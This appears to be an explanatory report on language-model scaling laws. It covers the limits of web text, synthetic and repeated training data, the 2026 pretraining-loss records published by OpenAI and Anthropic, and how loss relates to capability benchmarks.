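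Filtering breaks the PAC assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suppose a filter keeps 13% of documents, and a model trained on them has a guaranteed error of at most 5% on similar documents. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 87%, so the model's error on the raw web could be as high as 88%. Conversely, a model with a 5% error on the raw web can have an error of at most 5/0.13, or 38%, on the documents that pass the filter. These limits are too loose to be of much use, and the actual effect in the experiments is far milder.

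Mohri and colleagues suspect that language models handle changes in the mix of topics and styles well, but do badly when the correct continuation of a text changes. For example, enough pages with the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model a false fact at any scale. The researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions in four academic subjects, and found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

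### How much text is left

A fitted learning curve can be extrapolated to 10^14 or 10^15 tokens whether or not that much text exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates when the supply of text will run out, and the forecast was revised in 2024. It estimates that Google's index has about 250 billion pages with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that the whole indexed web has about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). It assumes that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the group that did the research, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

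The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would take a little over four years to reach the stock of 400 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues project. The median forecast for reaching it is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla recipe, the date is about a year earlier.

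Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out in 2026, and later revised the forecast to allow for better use of existing text, including training on the same sources several times. The effective stock therefore already allows for repeating text up to five times. A developer who multiplies it again by the number of epochs counts the benefit of repetition twice.

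By late 2026, it was still unclear whether the forecast for public text as a whole would hold. The run in the earlier example would use 41 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, about a tenth of the projected stock, or 220 trillion at 600 tokens per parameter, more than half of it. Developers of the largest models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to using up the stock. The loss records in the next section give indirect evidence.

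Training text is already scarce in languages other than English. In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, Stan (2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national training datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share also holds for tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering.

For a model of fixed size, the fitted formulas suggest that using the remaining text to go from 41 trillion to 400 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.03 nats with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.01 with the refit, even if all the tokens were new. Formulas in which size and text interact can give a reduction several times as large. The larger effect of running out of text is that developers could no longer scale text and parameters together, so their learning curve would become one in which only the model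 grows.

Adding a term to the curve does not fix this, because the problem is the limited range of D rather than the curve's shape. The developer instead has to fit loss as a function of model size and epochs at a fixed U. PAC learning assumes that the learner can draw as many examples as the bound requires, which fails when the supply of text is finite. If a model has trained on the entire public web, no text from that source is left to test it on, so the test text has to come from a later year or another source.

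### Text that models write

Developers can enlarge a text collection by having a model rewrite it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to paraphrase each document up to 16 times, in formats such as questions and answers or tables. They then trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on the originals plus either the paraphrases or repeated copies. In their formula, each extra token is worth between 0 and 1 fresh tokens, and the total value of the extra tokens levels off at a ceiling that depends on model size and on tokens per parameter. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of the original text, calculated from their fitted constants at 20 tokens per parameter.

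| Model size | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrases were better for the smallest models and nearly useless for large ones, but the last two rows lie outside the range of the experiments. The experiments also used the same paraphrasing model for students of every size, and a model with 7 billion parameters may have little to learn from one a quarter of its size. A stronger paraphraser might change every value in the column.

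Qin and colleagues' figures for repetition conflict with those of Chai and Xiong, who found that the value of a repeated token rises with the number of tokens per parameter and, when that number is fixed, hardly depends on model size. Chai and Xiong's method looks more reliable because they read this value from measured runs on fresh text, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it by inverting a fitted formula, which magnifies small errors in the fit. Qin and colleagues' fit for repeated runs was typically off by about 3.5% of the loss, more than most of the gains from repetition.

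Other results on synthetic text are more favourable. Qin and colleagues cite one study which found that rewriting web documents made pretraining about three times faster, and another which found that a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times faster. Faster pretraining reduces computation, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer needs less original text.

Kim and colleagues studied that question by training eight models on their 200 million tokens, generating new text with the combination, and training a fresh 300-million-parameter model on the mixture of real and generated text. Its loss was 3.36 nats, against 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the real text alone. A fresh model also did better than its teacher when the teacher was a single model of the same size. The generated text can't contain information about language that the 200 million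 tokens lacked, but it helps because ordinary training extracts only part of the information in them.

Villalobos and colleagues warn that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their text can become more uniform and less like human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. They expect synthetic text to work best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. The checker adds information that the original text didn't contain.

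A fitted curve can include synthetic text as an added term like the one for repetition, but its constants must be refitted whenever the generator, the prompts or the mixture changes. Synthetic text also violates the PAC assumptions that examples are independent and come from the human distribution, because it is drawn from the generator's distribution and depends on the sample used to train the generator. A valid count of examples would include only human text, including the text used to train the generator.

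Developers also collect model-written text from the web unintentionally. Mohri and colleagues used web pages from before 2023, which probably contain little of it, and they expect its share to grow in newer pages. They don't know whether it will do harm. Anyone who extends a curve fitted to the older pages assumes that it won't, and only new runs on recent pages can test that assumption.

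## What the published loss records of frontier models show

The fitted curves, the theories of the exponent and the studies of web text all come from models much smaller than those AI companies sell. The companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models. One exception was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which showed that GPT-4's final loss on held-out code was close to the prediction of a power law fitted to much smaller runs. This directly tested a fitted curve at full scale, but the curve related loss to training computation rather than the amount of text, and the report covered only one large model. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a series of losses going back to 2022, and on 4 December Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied with its own. These records cover several generations of models, but they are a weaker check on the fitted curves, mostly because neither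 company disclosed how much text its models were trained on.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of 13 base models (models with no training beyond pretraining), starting with GPT-3.5. The losses, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training.

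*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists approximate losses of 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent unnamed model with strong results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct tokens therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. These losses, measured on code, are much lower than Chinchilla's loss of about 2 nats on Wikipedia articles, probably because code is more repetitive than prose.

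METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the series two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 nats per year before that date and by 0.156 nats per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. METR has since updated its estimate to four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

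The ratio is so uncertain partly because the earlier decline was not steady. A fall of 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to February 2026 totals 0.07 to 0.09 nats, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's slow line therefore averages one early drop with a long flat stretch.

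A scaling law with fixed constants predicts neither the flat stretch nor the acceleration. Suppose a developer keeps the same training recipe and multiplies its training text by 2.4 each year, the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. With b = 0.28, the data term shrinks by 22% a year. A data term that starts at 0.40 nats falls by 0.087 in the first year, 0.068 in the second and 0.053 in the third. The loss should therefore fall a little more slowly each year, but OpenAI's fell much faster in 2026.

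### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper that gave the exponent of 0.095, replied for the company. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the loss of Anthropic's own models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the loss of the November model is much lower.

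Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights. Comparing the shapes still takes care, because if one company's code is twice as hard to predict as the other's, the same proportional improvement will look twice as steep on it. The date of a bend is easier to compare than the slope.

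Techkoll reports that METR compared the shapes of the loss curves and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The way OpenAI measured loss could have distorted the curve. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 270 nats. Its loss per token is 0.90 if one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and 1.00 if another cuts it into 270, although the model predicts the file equally well in both cases.

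OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 in the old units, and some of the flat stretch would be an artifact. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the switch can't have caused a break in February 2026.

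The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a few odd files can sway the average. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. But all the models were tested on the same files, and a file that is hard for every model raises the whole curve without changing its slope. The test set could produce the break only if it suited the 2026 models in particular.

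Ord's other objection describes one way that could happen. If recent models train on a larger share of code, their loss on code will fall even if they have improved less at predicting other text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures how well a model fits each of 546 kinds of English text and code. OpenAI published results for only one kind.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes Ord's objection less worrying but doesn't rule out a shift in OpenAI's training mixture.

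If most of the fall is real, a backlog of unused research improvements may explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and gw guesses that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, which would have left enough time. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

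The other possible explanation is that AI has sped up the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from an assessment of research at Anthropic, which METR published earlier in November, that AI is already accelerating AI research much more than Davidson had expected. That evidence concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. Pachocki, as quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That is a forecast, so it doesn't explain the 2026 losses.

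If the cause is a backlog, the loss should go back to falling slowly once the backlog runs out, but if AI is speeding up research, the curve should stay steep. OpenAI's internal model from November has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, which fits both accounts, because gw allows for several scale-ups in a row. Anthropic's curve is a little more informative. A backlog at OpenAI can't have lowered Claude's loss, so the slight acceleration at Anthropic must have another cause. But the fact that it was only slight suggests that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. The losses of 2027 models should make this clearer.

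### Dates instead of tokens

Unlike a learning curve, these charts have the date on their horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training computation on that axis. This would help, but it would still mix the effects of text and model size.

The one public clue about training computation gives only a loose idea of how much text was used. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. By the usual estimate, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6·N·D operations, so a run of 10^26 operations processes 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 100 trillion at 600. Some of those tokens may be repeats.

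Without token counts, connecting the series to a data exponent requires assumptions. The table assumes b = 0.28, a fixed recipe and a model large enough for its size not to matter. It shows how much more text would explain the fall from about 0.90 nats, where most of OpenAI's models stood from 2023 to 2025, to 0.76. The last column shows how much more a further fall to 0.70 would take. The floor for this test set is unknown. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.22 on a different collection of code, and Farseer gave none.

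| Assumed floor, nats | Text needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Text needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.22 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.6 | 9.4 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.7 | 74 times | No amount is enough |

The published losses don't determine the exponent either. With a floor of 0.5, the fall to 0.76 implies b = 0.39 if OpenAI tripled its training text, 0.19 if it used ten times as much and 0.13 if it used thirty times as much. That range includes most of the exponents that researchers have measured for language models, so the series doesn't confirm or refute any of them.

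If a developer doesn't train larger models on more text, its loss stays flat whatever the exponent is, so a flat stretch in the series is not evidence of a flat learning curve. In 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* judged that returns to pretraining had weakened, partly because GPT-5 probably did not have a much better base model than its predecessors. OpenAI's record supports the observation about GPT-5. But GPT-4o and o3, which came out eleven months apart, had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, which suggests that OpenAI did little new pretraining in between.

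The record is more useful for showing how soon a forecast can become inaccurate. Extending METR's slow line from February to November 2026 would have overestimated the loss by about 0.10 nats, or 11%. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi run was accurate to within 0.2%, but Marin kept its training recipe fixed and knew its token counts.

For comparison, the Chinchilla formula predicts that unlimited text would lower the loss of a model with 500 billion parameters and 10^13 training tokens by at most 5%. The two percentages come from different kinds of text, and part of OpenAI's gain may come from larger runs. Even so, nine months of changes to recipe, computation and data together moved the loss about twice as far from its old trend as the formula allows for text alone. The formula's constants describe a training recipe from 2022, so this doesn't show that the formula is wrong. Kim and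 colleagues found that a better recipe mainly changes the constant A. This may also hold at the frontier, but nobody can test it on a series without token counts.

### Loss and ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what people want from a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses of four OpenAI models, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan used, in the last column. Epoch AI builds this index by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

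| Model | Pretraining loss, nats | Kaplan's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by about 20 points, roughly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Models such as o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The base model's loss reflects neither change. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern, as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on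 Kaplan's index.

GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still matters. It was larger than GPT-4o, had a lower loss, and scored about ten points higher without being a reasoning model. But it came out nine months later, so some of those points may come from other improvements. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but Epoch AI puts them 21 points apart.

Epoch AI's frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year for models with it. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI sped up at first. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, during the years when its loss was nearly flat, and Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, also caused Anthropic's speed-up.

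The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. This may be because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and OpenAI's loss fell steeply while its capability scores kept rising at almost exactly the earlier rate. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's main model went from 153.3 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2) to 161.1 in July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol), or about 13.5 points a year. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a hypothesis on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly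 changes. Under this hypothesis, the contributions of pretraining and token use to OpenAI's models have varied over time, so a burst of progress in pretraining need not produce a burst in the scores.

Using 19 open-weight models, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch AI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokenizer. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved (the 95% interval for this share is 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the largest closed models, a perfect forecast of their loss would miss about half of the yearly gain in score. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and the sample covers only 18 months.

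This gap is central to the dispute between the two companies. Pachocki published the losses to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and stay below each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to a limit based on it. Kaplan argues that such a limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers could shift the loss by changing their training set-up or the format of the test. The limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. As an extreme example of a misleading loss, Ivanov describes a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

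Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but, Aubard reports, doesn't know which ones. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months on METR's fast line and in about three years on its slow line. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.
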